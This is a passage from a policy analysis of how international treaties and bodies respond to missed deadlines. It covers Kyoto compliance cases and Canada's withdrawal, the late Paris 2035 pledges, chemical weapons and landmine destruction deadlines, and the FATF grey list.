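| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 11 months |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

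Croatia took so long because it disputed the ruling. It had added 3.5 million tonnes to the base-year figure used to calculate its allowance, and the expert reviewers rejected the addition, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*. Croatia appealed, withdrew the appeal in August 2011 and accepted the reviewers' figures that December, and it could trade again six weeks later.

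The branch checked that parties had fixed their problems before granting their requests. It put off Ukraine's request in February 2012 because some of the promised measures were not yet in place, and it turned down Lithuania's first request that July. It was more lenient with Slovakia, which was in breach in 2012 but kept its trading rights because only part of its reporting system had failed.

All six countries made the repairs, most of them within a year. The sanction suited the problem because it took away something valuable at once and a country could end it with fairly modest administrative work. Trading rights were worth most to the former communist countries, which had surplus units to sell because their emissions had collapsed with their heavy industry. Some of the six would probably have fixed their systems anyway, and the UNFCCC lists a second, later case against Ukraine. Hiring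 statisticians is also much easier than cutting a country's emissions, so these cases are weak evidence of how the branch would have fared against a country far over its limit.

### Canada's withdrawal

Canada's Kyoto target was to keep average emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, which allowed it 2,792 million tonnes over five years. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act* (2012) put the expected overshoot at about 805 million tonnes, or 29 percent. The penalty was 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne, so Canada would have lost about 1,047 million tonnes from its next allowance. If that allowance had been the same size as the first, Canada would have had about 349 million tonnes a year left, compared with the 690 million it emitted in 2009.

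Others could see for years that Canada would miss its Kyoto target. In 2007 its parliament passed the *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act*, which required the government to publish a yearly plan for meeting the target. The first plan promised cuts of 282 million tonnes over the period, but by 2011 the figure had fallen to 27 million. The government had abandoned the industrial regulations that were supposed to supply more than 85 percent of the cuts in its 2009 plan. The auditors reported all this publicly, but the plans still fell far short of the target. Parliament, to which the auditors reported, repealed the law in June 2012.

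Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced in December 2011 that Canada would leave Kyoto. Maclean's' *Canada out of Kyoto* reproduces his statement, in which he gave three main reasons:

- Kyoto did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China, so global emissions would keep rising whatever Canada did.
- Staying would cost Canadians $14 billion, or $1,600 per family.
- An earlier Liberal government had signed with no intention of meeting the target and then done nothing for years.

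Kent was right that Kyoto's coverage was narrow, but this was already clear when Canada ratified the treaty in December 2002, since China had no target and the United States had rejected it. The $14 billion was the estimated cost of buying enough credits abroad to make up the shortfall, not a fine (Curry and McCarthy, 2011, *Canada formally abandons Kyoto Protocol*). That works out at about $17 a tonne. Kent's complaint about the Liberals is partly fair, but he also said that his own government had announced in 2006 that it would not implement Kyoto. Canada therefore missed its target mainly because it was unwilling to meet it, though by 2011 the delay had made it almost impossible to do so through cuts at home.

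Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, according to the United Nations' formal notice to other governments, *Canada* (2011). That was sixteen days before the five-year period ended. Environment Canada's *A Climate Change Plan* explains that governments were not due to file their final figures until April 2014. Compliance rulings would come only after that, so Canada could leave long before anyone could rule on its emissions.

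Canada's reason for leaving is less obvious. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reports that Canada, Japan and Russia had already refused to take on new Kyoto targets, so the deduction would have had no allowance to reduce. Had Canada stayed and bought no credits, the branch would have declared it in breach, demanded a plan and barred it from selling units it did not have to spare. The government most likely feared the public finding of a breach more than the numerical penalty, and the withdrawal clause let it escape both.

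The facilitative branch was meant to warn countries in Canada's position, but it first wrote to Canada in February 2012, two months after the notice of withdrawal. Canada replied that there was "little value in further engagement" because it would no longer be a party by the time of the assessment. The branch published the letters and closed the case. Because the branch relied on slow expert reviews, its first early warning came more than five years after the Canadian government said it would not comply.

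Canada was the first country to renounce Kyoto formally. Withdrawal remains a problem for other treaties with burdensome duties, as recent exits from the Mine Ban Treaty on landmines show.

### The missed Paris deadline

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target in a national pledge and must submit a new pledge every five years. The agreement has a compliance committee, but Article 15 makes it facilitative and non-punitive. If a country doesn't submit a pledge, the committee can talk to its government, help it find money or expertise, and recommend a plan, but it cannot fine the country or suspend any of its rights.

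Pledges for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025. Dunne's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025) reports that only 13 of the 195 parties had published theirs by then, and that the late countries produced 83 percent of global emissions. Dawn's *Almost all nations miss UN deadline for new climate targets* (2025) gives 10, from a UN database, and WWF's *Majority of big polluters miss February deadline for 2035 climate targets* lists 12.

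The deadline was probably feasible, although almost everyone missed it. The Marshall Islands, Saint Lucia and Ecuador filed on time, while most of the G20, the group of large economies, did not. Rich governments with big climate ministries could have written a pledge by February if they had treated the date as binding. Some had political reasons to wait, including uncertainty over what the United States would do, but they could still have filed.

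The UN climate secretariat did not penalise anyone. Its head, Simon Stiell, had called the pledges "the most important policy documents of this century", according to TAG24's *Almost all nations miss UN deadline for new climate targets*. He set a later, informal deadline of the end of September 2025 for countries that wanted their pledges included in the secretariat's next summary report. WWF already called this the "new September deadline" in its response to the February miss.

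Most countries missed the new date too. Dunne, in *Half of global emissions covered by 2035 climate pledges*, found that two-thirds, including India, Indonesia and Mexico, had still not filed after a climate summit in New York in late September. Mexico said it was still consulting its industries. Many governments now promised to file by COP30, that year's UN climate conference, which Brazil hosted in November.

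| Date | Parties that had filed | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 | 7% |
| Late September 2025 | about 65 | 33% |
| COP30, November 2025 | more than 110 | over 55% |
| August 2026 | 154 | 79% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86% |

The August 2026 count comes from a UN report described in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The latest count comes from a draft conference decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

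The second deadline, in September, had a modest effect at best. About 50 countries filed between February and late September, or roughly seven a month, and some of them would have filed then anyway. At least 45 more filed in the next seven weeks, before or during COP30. A single European Union pledge inflates that count because it covers the Union and its 27 members, but even without it, countries filed faster than before. The pace then fell to about four a month. The conference, where ministers had to face each other and the press, probably did more to speed up filing than the prospect of being included in a summary report, though governments may also have timed their pledges for publicity.

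The September date helped the secretariat, which needed the pledges to write its report, but it also gave late countries a new date without asking them to explain the delay or meet any conditions. It was closer to a general waiver than to the conditional extensions that Russia's funders tried to arrange. By November 2026 there was no new date, and the draft decision at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, merely urged the remaining countries to file "as soon as possible". Governments at that conference also failed to agree on a wider "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

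### Did the lack of penalties help or hurt?

Weak consequences may have made lateness normal under the Paris Agreement. Countries knew before February 2025 that nobody would punish them, without having to see others go unpunished first. Being late is also hardly embarrassing when more than 180 parties are late together. Lateness may also have spread to the progress reports that countries must file every two years. The first were due at the end of 2024, and 140 had arrived by November 2026, although the poorest countries and small island states may choose their own timing. The next are due on 31 December 2026.

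On the other reading, the lack of penalties kept nearly every country in the Paris Agreement. Kent estimated that Kyoto covered under 30 percent of global emissions before the 2011 Durban conference and under 13 percent after it. The Paris pledges filed by August 2026 covered 71 percent. Many of the countries that filed them want to keep deciding for themselves what they pledge. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that India, Egypt and the African and Arab groups opposed new top-down requirements for pledges at Antalya. Governments that object to rules about what a pledge must contain would very probably have objected to fines.

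The comparison with Kyoto exaggerates what leniency achieved. Kyoto's coverage was small largely because it gave developing countries no targets, and it would have been small even without a penalty. Leniency also didn't keep every country in the Paris Agreement. The United States filed its pledge on time and then left for the second time, under President Trump.

High membership is also a poor measure of how much countries have promised. According to the UN report, the pledges would cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets. Scientists say that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 percent from 2019 levels. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of shallow cooperation.

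Leniency is easiest to justify for the emissions targets themselves, which are expensive to meet and which governments might abandon under threat of a penalty. It is much harder to justify for missed filing deadlines. Six countries had their Kyoto trading rights suspended over poor reporting, and none of them left the treaty. But four were European Union members and Croatia was about to join, so these five had other reasons to stay. A similar penalty for late Paris pledges could be riskier with India or Indonesia.

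## Chemical weapons and landmines: destruction and clearance deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention set a final deadline for destroying stockpiles that could not be extended, and the United States and Russia both missed it. The Mine Ban Treaty lets countries that have not cleared their minefields request more than one extension. Inspectors can count shells and mines, so it is easier to tell whether a country has missed these deadlines than it was under Kyoto.

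### One extension and no more

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave countries with stockpiles ten years to destroy them. A country that expected to be late had until the end of the ninth year to request an extension from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The yearly conference of member states then decided whether to grant it, on the advice of a 41-member Executive Council. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) explains that an extension had to be as short as possible and could not run past the treaty's fifteenth anniversary, 29 April 2012.

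In December 2006 the conference gave South Korea until the end of 2008 and India until April 2009, and both finished early. It gave the United States and Russia until the last day the treaty allowed. Albania, which had only sixteen tons, never applied for an extension. Two days before its 2007 deadline, Albania told the Executive Council that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It finished by July.

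The American ambassador, Eric Javits, said that the United States was requesting an extension to April 2012 because that was the latest date the treaty allowed, but that "we do not expect to be able to meet that deadline", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022). The extension therefore replaced one unrealistic deadline with another, though his statement gave the other members six years' warning.

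In *15th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference*, OPCW director-general Üzümcü (2012) reported how far the two countries had got in destroying their weapons when the deadline passed. The figures cover the most dangerous weapons, such as those filled with sarin or mustard agent.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed by 29 April 2012 | 24,924 tonnes | 24,961 tonnes |
| Share of declared stockpile | 89.75% | 62.46% |
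| Left to destroy (approximate) | 2,850 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| Completion date planned in 2012 | September 2023 | December 2015 |
| Actual completion | 7 July 2023 | 27 September 2017 |

Russia and the United States had destroyed almost the same tonnage. Russia's percentage was lower because it had started with a much larger stockpile. The deadline was the same for all parties, regardless of stockpile size.

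### Why the two countries were late

The American programme was missing deadlines before the treaty existed. In the 1980s Congress ordered the Army to destroy the stockpile by September 1994. It later postponed the deadline to April 1997, and then again in 1991. The Army had planned to burn the weapons at three central sites, but Congress banned transporting them, so the Army had to build a plant at each of eight storage sites on the mainland. An assistant secretary of the Army told a congressional subcommittee in 1991 that the schedule would "not be a primary driver for this program" and that safety came first.

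People living near the sites feared the smoke, protested and went to court. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required the government to look for alternatives to incineration. The plants at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky therefore used chemical neutralisation for most of their weapons. Craig Williams, a local campaigner at Blue Grass, said the hardest part was persuading the military to give up incineration (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Both plants were still under construction when the 2012 deadline passed.

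So part of the delay was worthwhile. The treaty requires countries to give the highest priority to people's safety and the environment while they destroy weapons, which can conflict with meeting a fixed date. But safety doesn't explain all of the delay. David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Wyoming Public Media (2023) that the programme also suffered from underfunding, poor management and repeated changes of leadership. The United States did have the means to do the work. By the end of the 2022 budget year, it was due to have spent more than $41.7 billion on it, adjusted for inflation.

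Russia's case was closer to a real inability to meet the deadline. Money problems delayed its start until 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association. It then opened seven plants in stages, and the last, at Kizner, was still unfinished in April 2012. Üzümcü said in 2011 that the treaty's drafters had perhaps underestimated how much effort it would take to destroy the two biggest stockpiles. That seems right, though it was a weaker excuse by 2012, fifteen years after the treaty took effect.

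### The December 2011 decision

The members had to decide how to respond to a foreseeable breach, but the treaty had no non-compliance procedure. Asada, who took part in the final stage of the negotiations, recalls no discussion of including one. He suspects the negotiators thought the extension rules already covered missed deadlines.

Under the treaty, the conference can suspend a member's rights, but only after the Executive Council has asked that member to fix a problem by a set date and the member has failed to do so. The Council never made such a request and did not consider this process workable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, had thought the loss of voting rights was possible but unlikely. Amending the deadline was no easier, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it.

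The conference fell back on its general power to promote the treaty's aims. On 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline, it adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which covered the United States, Russia and Libya. If they were late, they had to finish "in the shortest time possible", pay for the work and its verification themselves, and accept these duties:

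- Each country had to submit a plan with a completion date and the approximate quantities it would destroy each year at each plant.
- At every regular session of the Executive Council, it had to report its progress and explain what it was doing about any problems.
- The director-general had to report separately, using information from the OPCW's own inspectors.
- The full conference would review progress every year.
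- A delegation from the Council would visit the United States and Russia in alternate years, inspect plants, and meet officials and, if possible, legislators. It would visit Libya every second year.

These terms resemble an extension with milestones, but legally the old deadline stayed in force, as Russia's 1996 ozone deadline had. The late countries chose their own "planned completion dates", and the decision set no consequence for missing them. It also avoided calling any country a violator, stating that the countries' inability to finish on time had nothing to do with their commitment to the treaty.

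The vote was 101 to 1, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Iran, which voted against, wanted the decision to acknowledge non-compliance, report it to the United Nations, set a short time limit and call a special conference to review the results. Its ambassador attacked the United States at length but didn't mention Russia, which had five times as much left to destroy. The American ambassador called this a "political rant". Sergey Batsanov, the treaty's former chief Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme.

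Iran's motives may have been poor, but its legal point was sound. Koplow (2013), in *Train Wreck*, concludes that both countries were in "material breach", the legal term for a serious violation, even though neither acted in bad faith. He rejects the usual excuses of impossibility, changed circumstances and *force majeure*. He also worries that the muted response spared the United States embarrassment at the time but weakened the general expectation that countries meet arms control deadlines. He thinks Washington should have admitted the breach openly and accepted some consequences.

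His worry about precedent is reasonable, but the 2011 decision required the late countries to explain their delays several times a year, which made it very different from an unexplained waiver. Its weakness was that these briefings were closed to the public.

Japan was soon in a similar position. It had the same final deadline, April 2012, for destroying the chemical weapons that its army had abandoned in China during the Second World War. By then it had destroyed 35,636 of the 47,189 weapons found. In February 2012 the Executive Council accepted a destruction plan drawn up by Japan and China, much as it was about to do for the others. The December decision can't have caused Japan's delay, because the work was already far behind, but the Council already had a response to missed deadlines and used it again.

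The decision treated Libya almost exactly like the United States, although Libya had much better reasons for being late. A heating unit failed in February 2011, civil war broke out, and United Nations sanctions blocked the replacement part. The new government then found and declared weapons that Muammar Gaddafi's government had hidden. Libya's case differed in the help it received, with Canada paying for equipment and Germany and the United States also giving assistance, according to the OPCW (2013).

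### Foreign money for Russian plants

Other governments had been paying for some of Russia's work for years. The American Nunn–Lugar programme was set up after the Cold War to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. It funded most of the plant at Shchuchye at a cost of about $1 billion, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and other weapons threats. In 2002 the G8 group of large economies pledged up to $20 billion over ten years for this kind of work, including destroying chemical weapons.

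Germany helped design the plants and supplied much of the machinery, including an incinerator and a system for draining munitions, according to *The forgotten science of cooperative threat reduction* from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The European Union paid for filters.

Russia still paid for most of it. Space War's *Chemical Weapon Disarmament Rows* reported a forecast that spending up to April 2012 would total 160.4 billion roubles from the federal budget and 34.2 billion from abroad, a foreign share of about 18 percent. It also noted that some donors were slow to deliver. The aid mattered most early on, when Russia had little money and few working plants. Unlike the ozone funders, the donors did not make their aid depend on a treaty committee's approval, so it gave the OPCW no leverage over Russia's timetable.

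### Why both countries finished

Russia finished first, at Kizner, with help from other countries. OPCW (2017) confirmed that it had destroyed all 39,967 tonnes of its stockpile. The United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, at the Blue Grass plant on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). That was more than eleven years after the final deadline, but nearly three months before the completion date it had given in 2012.

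Neither country faced a penalty, so *p* in the waiver model was close to zero. Both finished anyway, mainly because they gained little from keeping the weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile more than a decade before the treaty took effect, without waiting for Moscow to do the same. Koplow judged that what remained in 2013 had little military significance. The stockpiles were also dangerous and expensive. Because both countries wanted to be rid of their weapons, their cases provide little evidence of how a gentle response would work on a country that wanted to keep its own.

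Concern for its reputation probably helped push the United States to finish near the end. Laura Gross, the State Department official responsible for the treaty, told a citizens' commission in Colorado in 2021 that the United States did not want Russia, China, Iran and Syria to be able to "use potential delays against us". American diplomats were then accusing Syria and Russia of using chemical weapons, which made the remaining US stockpile awkward. People living near the Pueblo plant in Colorado also had their own reasons to want the work finished.

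The effect of the reporting and visits is harder to judge. The American date held for eleven years, although the programme had missed most of its earlier dates. Regular questioning may have helped, but the date was also cautious. Russia's record is more mixed. Russia destroyed 4,425 tonnes in 2011, and at that rate it would have cleared the remaining 15,000 tonnes in about three and a half years, close to its planned date of December 2015. Instead it averaged about 2,800 tonnes a year, and by May 2015 its planned date had moved to the end of 2020, according to the OPCW's *Major milestone reached as 90% of global chemical weapon stocks destroyed* (2015). The reviews did not prevent this delay, though Russia finished three years ahead of the new date.

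"Finished" also refers only to declared weapons. The United States accuses Russia of leaving weapons out of its declaration and of using the nerve agent Novichok, which poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in England in 2018. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and has never fully accounted for its stockpile. As with the ozone treaty's self-reported data, the OPCW could verify declared weapons to the kilogram but had much more trouble with undeclared ones.

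### Landmines: extensions that can be renewed

The Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in March 1999, bans anti-personnel landmines, which a person sets off by stepping on them. Under its two main deadlines, a country must destroy its stockpile within four years of joining (Article 4) and clear the mines already in its soil within ten years (Article 5).

A country can ask to extend its clearance deadline by up to ten years at a time. In its request, it must explain how much more time it needs and why, what it has done so far, what money and equipment it has, and how the delay will affect people living near the mines. It normally submits the request about nine months before the members' annual meeting. A small committee of member states analyses the request with advice from outside specialists and often sends back questions, which the country can answer by revising its plan. The members then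 decide, by majority vote if necessary. A country that needs still more time must repeat this process and also show what it did with the last extension.

The first clearance deadlines fell in 2009, so the first requests came the year before. Fifteen countries asked in 2008, and the members granted every request. Twelve years later the group looked like this:

| Position at the end of 2020 | Countries |
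|---|---|
| Finished after one extension | Jordan, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Finished after asking more than once | Denmark, Mozambique, United Kingdom |
| Asked more than once, not finished | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Chad, Croatia, Ecuador, Peru, Senegal, Thailand, Yemen, Zimbabwe |

Twelve of the fifteen came back for more time, and six finished. Zimbabwe had asked for an extension five times by 2017. Its early extensions lasted only about two years each, because it had not yet surveyed its minefields well enough to say how long the work would take. Short extensions like these work as milestones, because the country gets enough time to find out how big the problem is and then has to return with a proper plan. Long extensions based on vague plans are harder to defend.

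Repeated requests are not good evidence of bad faith, though. Yemen has been at war for much of the period, and a country often doesn't know how many mines it has until it starts looking.

### The Falkland Islands

The United Kingdom had until 1 March 2009 to clear the Falklands of mines, and it could easily afford the work. Argentine forces had laid most of the mines during the 1982 war. The minefields were fenced, and few people lived in the territory. When Britain asked for an extension in 2008, it had carried out a feasibility study but had not cleared a single minefield under the treaty. It asked for the full ten years allowed, citing the difficult terrain, the fragile environment and the absence of civilian casualties.

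Other members and campaigners objected that a rich country was asking for the longest possible extension with no plan for using it. The members still granted it, but recorded Britain's commitment to explain by mid-2010 how clearance was going and what would follow. Work began in late 2009, with a team of mostly Zimbabwean deminers. Britain got a second extension in 2018, to March 2024, and finished on 14 November 2020.

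The timing suggests that having to justify itself pushed Britain into starting, though the feasibility study was already done and the government might have begun anyway. The second request was easy to grant because Britain could by then point to cleared ground.

Britain finished clearing landmines eleven years and eight months after its original deadline, and the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons eleven years and two months after its final one. The United States was in breach throughout its delay, while Britain never was. This difference mattered less than one might expect, because both countries ended up presenting plans, reporting progress and answering questions.

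### Stockpiles: four years and no extension

Article 4 has no extension clause. Most countries met its deadline, and members have together destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The stricter rule probably explains little of this, since mines in a warehouse are far easier to destroy than mines in a field because the owner knows where they are.

Four countries with large stockpiles missed the date:

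| Country | Deadline | Mines to destroy (approximate) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | March 2008 | 3 million | Finished June 2011 |
| Belarus | March 2008 | 3.4 million | Finished April 2017 |
| Greece | March 2008 | 1.6 million | Unfinished in 2022 |
| Ukraine | June 2010 | 6 million | Unfinished in 2022 |

Belarus and Ukraine had inherited millions of Soviet PFM mines, small plastic devices filled with liquid explosive. Nobody can safely take them apart, and burning them gives off toxic fumes. Belarus couldn't afford a suitable plant and finished only after the European Union funded one. Greece had ordinary mines and more money. It hired contractors to destroy the mines abroad, but disputes and an explosion at a plant in Bulgaria delayed the work. The other members repeatedly named all four countries at meetings and pressed them for completion dates, but imposed no penalty.

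These countries could not apply for an extension, so they were in breach as soon as they missed the deadline, whatever their reasons. They also did not have to prepare the detailed request that Article 5 requires of a late country. As a result, the rule that looks stricter produced less information from the countries that broke it. The chemical weapons treaty had the same gap until its members created the 2011 reporting duties.

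### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Their withdrawals took effect six months after each notice, between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they cited the military threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Under the treaty, a country at war also cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

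The five countries left the treaty because they objected to the ban itself, and deadlines had little to do with it. They had complied with the treaty. All five had destroyed their stockpiles on time, including more than a million mines that Finland destroyed by the end of 2015, and none had a clearance deadline to meet. Canada, by contrast, left Kyoto when it was about to miss its target. No system of extensions or penalties could have dealt with the five countries' objection.

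Ukraine missed both its stockpile destruction deadline and its 2016 clearance deadline, and did not obtain an extension for clearance until 2018. It suspended the treaty because of the war, not because of these delays. But the delay in destroying its stockpile left it with about 3.3 million mines in storage when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Finland and Poland, which had met their deadlines, would have to make or buy new mines.

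## The FATF grey list: public listing with financial consequences

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on illegal money, and banks and investors may treat those countries as riskier. A country that misses its deadlines can therefore lose money without a vote to punish it, even though the FATF can't issue fines. The chemical weapons and landmine treaties imposed no financial penalty for missed deadlines.

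The G7 group of large economies set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering (disguising the criminal origin of money). After the attacks of September 2001, the FATF also took on terrorist financing. It has 40 recommendations for governments, such as making terrorist financing a crime and having banks check who their customers are, but these are not legally binding. The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

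### From review to listing

Morris, Howell and de Koker (2021), in *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting*, describe the process as it stood that year:

1. Reviewers from other governments rate a country's laws against each of the 40 recommendations. They also rate how well its system works in practice, in 11 areas.
2. The country enters a closer review if it does badly enough. Failing 20 of the 40 recommendations is sufficient, and so is a "low" rating in six of the 11 areas. Another government can also nominate it because of a specific risk.
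3. The country has a year to fix the problems before the FATF may identify it publicly.
4. If it makes too little progress, it agrees an action plan with the FATF, and its political leaders commit to carrying the plan out by set dates. The FATF can then put it on the grey list.
5. The FATF meets every February, June and October and publishes an updated list each time.
6. Once the country has completed all or nearly all of the plan, inspectors visit to check that the reforms are real and likely to last. If they are satisfied, the FATF can remove the country at its next meeting.

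A country that makes too little progress can move to the black list. The FATF then asks all governments to require their banks to check dealings with that country more closely. In the worst cases it also calls for countermeasures, which restrict those dealings.

The FATF puts a country on the grey list before the deadlines in the country's action plan, and any consequences begin with the listing. In June 2026 the list had 22 jurisdictions, ranging from Monaco and Kuwait to Haiti and South Sudan, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) records that Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had just joined the list and that Algeria and Namibia had just left it.

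### Pakistan: new dates, but no relief

The FATF put Pakistan back on the grey list in June 2018, about three years after removing it. Pakistan's plan had 27 items, mostly on terrorist financing, and the last was due in autumn 2019.

| FATF meeting | Items largely complete | What the FATF did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5 of 27 | Set a new date of February 2020 and threatened further action |
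| February 2020 | 14 of 27 | Set a new date of June 2020 and repeated the threat |
| October 2020 | 21 of 27 | Set a new date of February 2021 |
| February 2021 | 24 of 27 | Set a new date of June 2021 |
| June 2021 | 26 of 27 | Added a second plan with seven items |
| June 2022 | All 34 | Approved an inspection visit |
| October 2022 | All 34 | Removed Pakistan from the list |

The FATF threatened to ask governments to warn their banks about business with Pakistan if Pakistan failed to make significant progress. Pakistan always had some progress to show. In February 2020, for example, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of terrorist financing days before a FATF meeting. Saeed had founded the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

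Pakistan missed the new dates but kept working through the plan, even though under the waiver model so many new dates should have taught it that it could ignore them. It probably kept working because a new date brought no relief. Pakistan stayed on the list the whole time, and three times a year the FATF publicly reported how many items were unfinished. Pakistan also needed money from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose 2019 loan programme called for progress on the same plan, so the grey list doesn't fully explain why it kept working.

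The consequences of listing do not ease as a country works through its plan. Pakistan was still on the list after completing 26 of its 27 items. The remaining item, on investigating and prosecuting senior figures in terrorist groups, took another year. This all-or-nothing design keeps up the pressure to finish the hardest item, but a country gains little from being nearly done.

### Iran: the threat carried out

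Iran was already on the black list, under countermeasures, when it agreed to an action plan in June 2016. In return, the FATF suspended the countermeasures for a year, and later extended the suspension. The plan expired in January 2018 with important parts unfinished, and the FATF then extended the suspension six more times, for about four months each. It brought back some countermeasures in June 2019 and more that October. It also set February 2020 as the final date for Iran to ratify two United Nations conventions, one on organised crime and one on terrorist financing. Iran didn't ratify them, and the FATF reimposed the countermeasures in full on 21 February 2020.

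Iran had less to gain from compliance than Pakistan did. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018 and was threatening to punish foreign banks that did business with Iran, so most of them would have stayed away whatever the FATF decided. American sanctions therefore made S, the extra harm from being listed, quite small in the formula D < p × S. Compliance was also politically difficult, because Iranian hardliners feared that the conventions would restrict support for allies such as Hezbollah.

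Once the countermeasures were back in place, the FATF had little left to threaten Iran with. *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), the FATF's black-list statement of June 2026, lists the reports Iran had filed since February 2020, the first of which dates from January 2024. In 2025 Iran's leadership approved both conventions, with conditions. According to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026), the FATF acknowledged in February 2026 that Iran had re-engaged but kept it on the black list. Iran was still on the list in June.

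In October 2022, the FATF also moved Myanmar from the grey list to the black list for missing its deadlines, about a year after Myanmar's plan had expired. At the same meeting, it took Pakistan off the grey list. The FATF asked for closer checks on Myanmar but not for countermeasures.

### How a list becomes a cost

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls the process "unofficial market enforcement". It starts with banks' fear of their regulators, which require closer checks on risky customers and fine banks that don't do them. Fines for failures in money-laundering controls came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, by her account. The rules don't define a risky customer, but the grey list gives banks a simple way to identify one, because they can add a customer's country to their risk models as one more number.

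Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive. Some foreign banks leave because their business there is too small to pay for the extra checks. Local banks are affected first, and Morse found that they often press their own governments for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for it. Foreign bank lending there hardly changed when the country first went on the grey list, but it fell steeply once the FATF threatened a worse listing.

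Under this arrangement, FATF members only have to agree that a country's plan is unfinished, which spares them the awkwardness of punishing another government themselves. Zerden (2022) notes in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, that a listed government cannot lobby the FATF to stop the banks from responding, because the banks act on their own.

Public listing works only if third parties have their own reasons to act. A scoreboard of countries that are late in implementing European Union laws, or a scorecard that grades AI companies on safety, costs a late party money only if investors, customers or insurers use it in their decisions.

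### Did listed countries change their laws faster?

Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law against terrorist financing. In 2009, the year before the current list began, about 20 percent of the countries that the FATF never listed had such a law, and none of the countries it went on to list did. Almost every listed country had one five years after listing, while an unlisted country had about a 25 percent chance of adopting one over the same period.

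She also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. That fits the other figures if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption at any given moment. An unlisted country with a 25 percent chance of adopting a strong law within five years has a 75 percent chance of not adopting one. At eight times the rate, that chance falls to 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, so about 90 percent of listed countries would adopt the law.

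The FATF listed these countries because their rules were weak, and a better law was often a condition of getting off the list. Some would have caught up anyway, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Morse also found that countries where cross-border banking mattered most adopted the laws fastest, as her theory predicts. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries.

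### How much does listing cost?

The evidence on financial effects is much less settled. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, studied quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on a grey list. Because investment also depends on factors such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, the paper started with 2,842 possible control variables. It used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select those that best predicted either capital flows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that held them constant.

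They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each accounted for roughly 3 points. When they counted only the quarters immediately before and after the announcement, the estimate was 4.8 percent.

A fall of 7.6 percent is suspiciously large, close to a typical quarterly drop in the countries hit by the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Listings made up only 0.7 percent of the observations, and the data include an earlier FATF blacklist, from the early 2000s, which member governments backed with their own financial warnings and sanctions. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, attributes that list's power mainly to this coercion. She also finds that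 the list lowered income per person over the next decade in a third of the countries studied.

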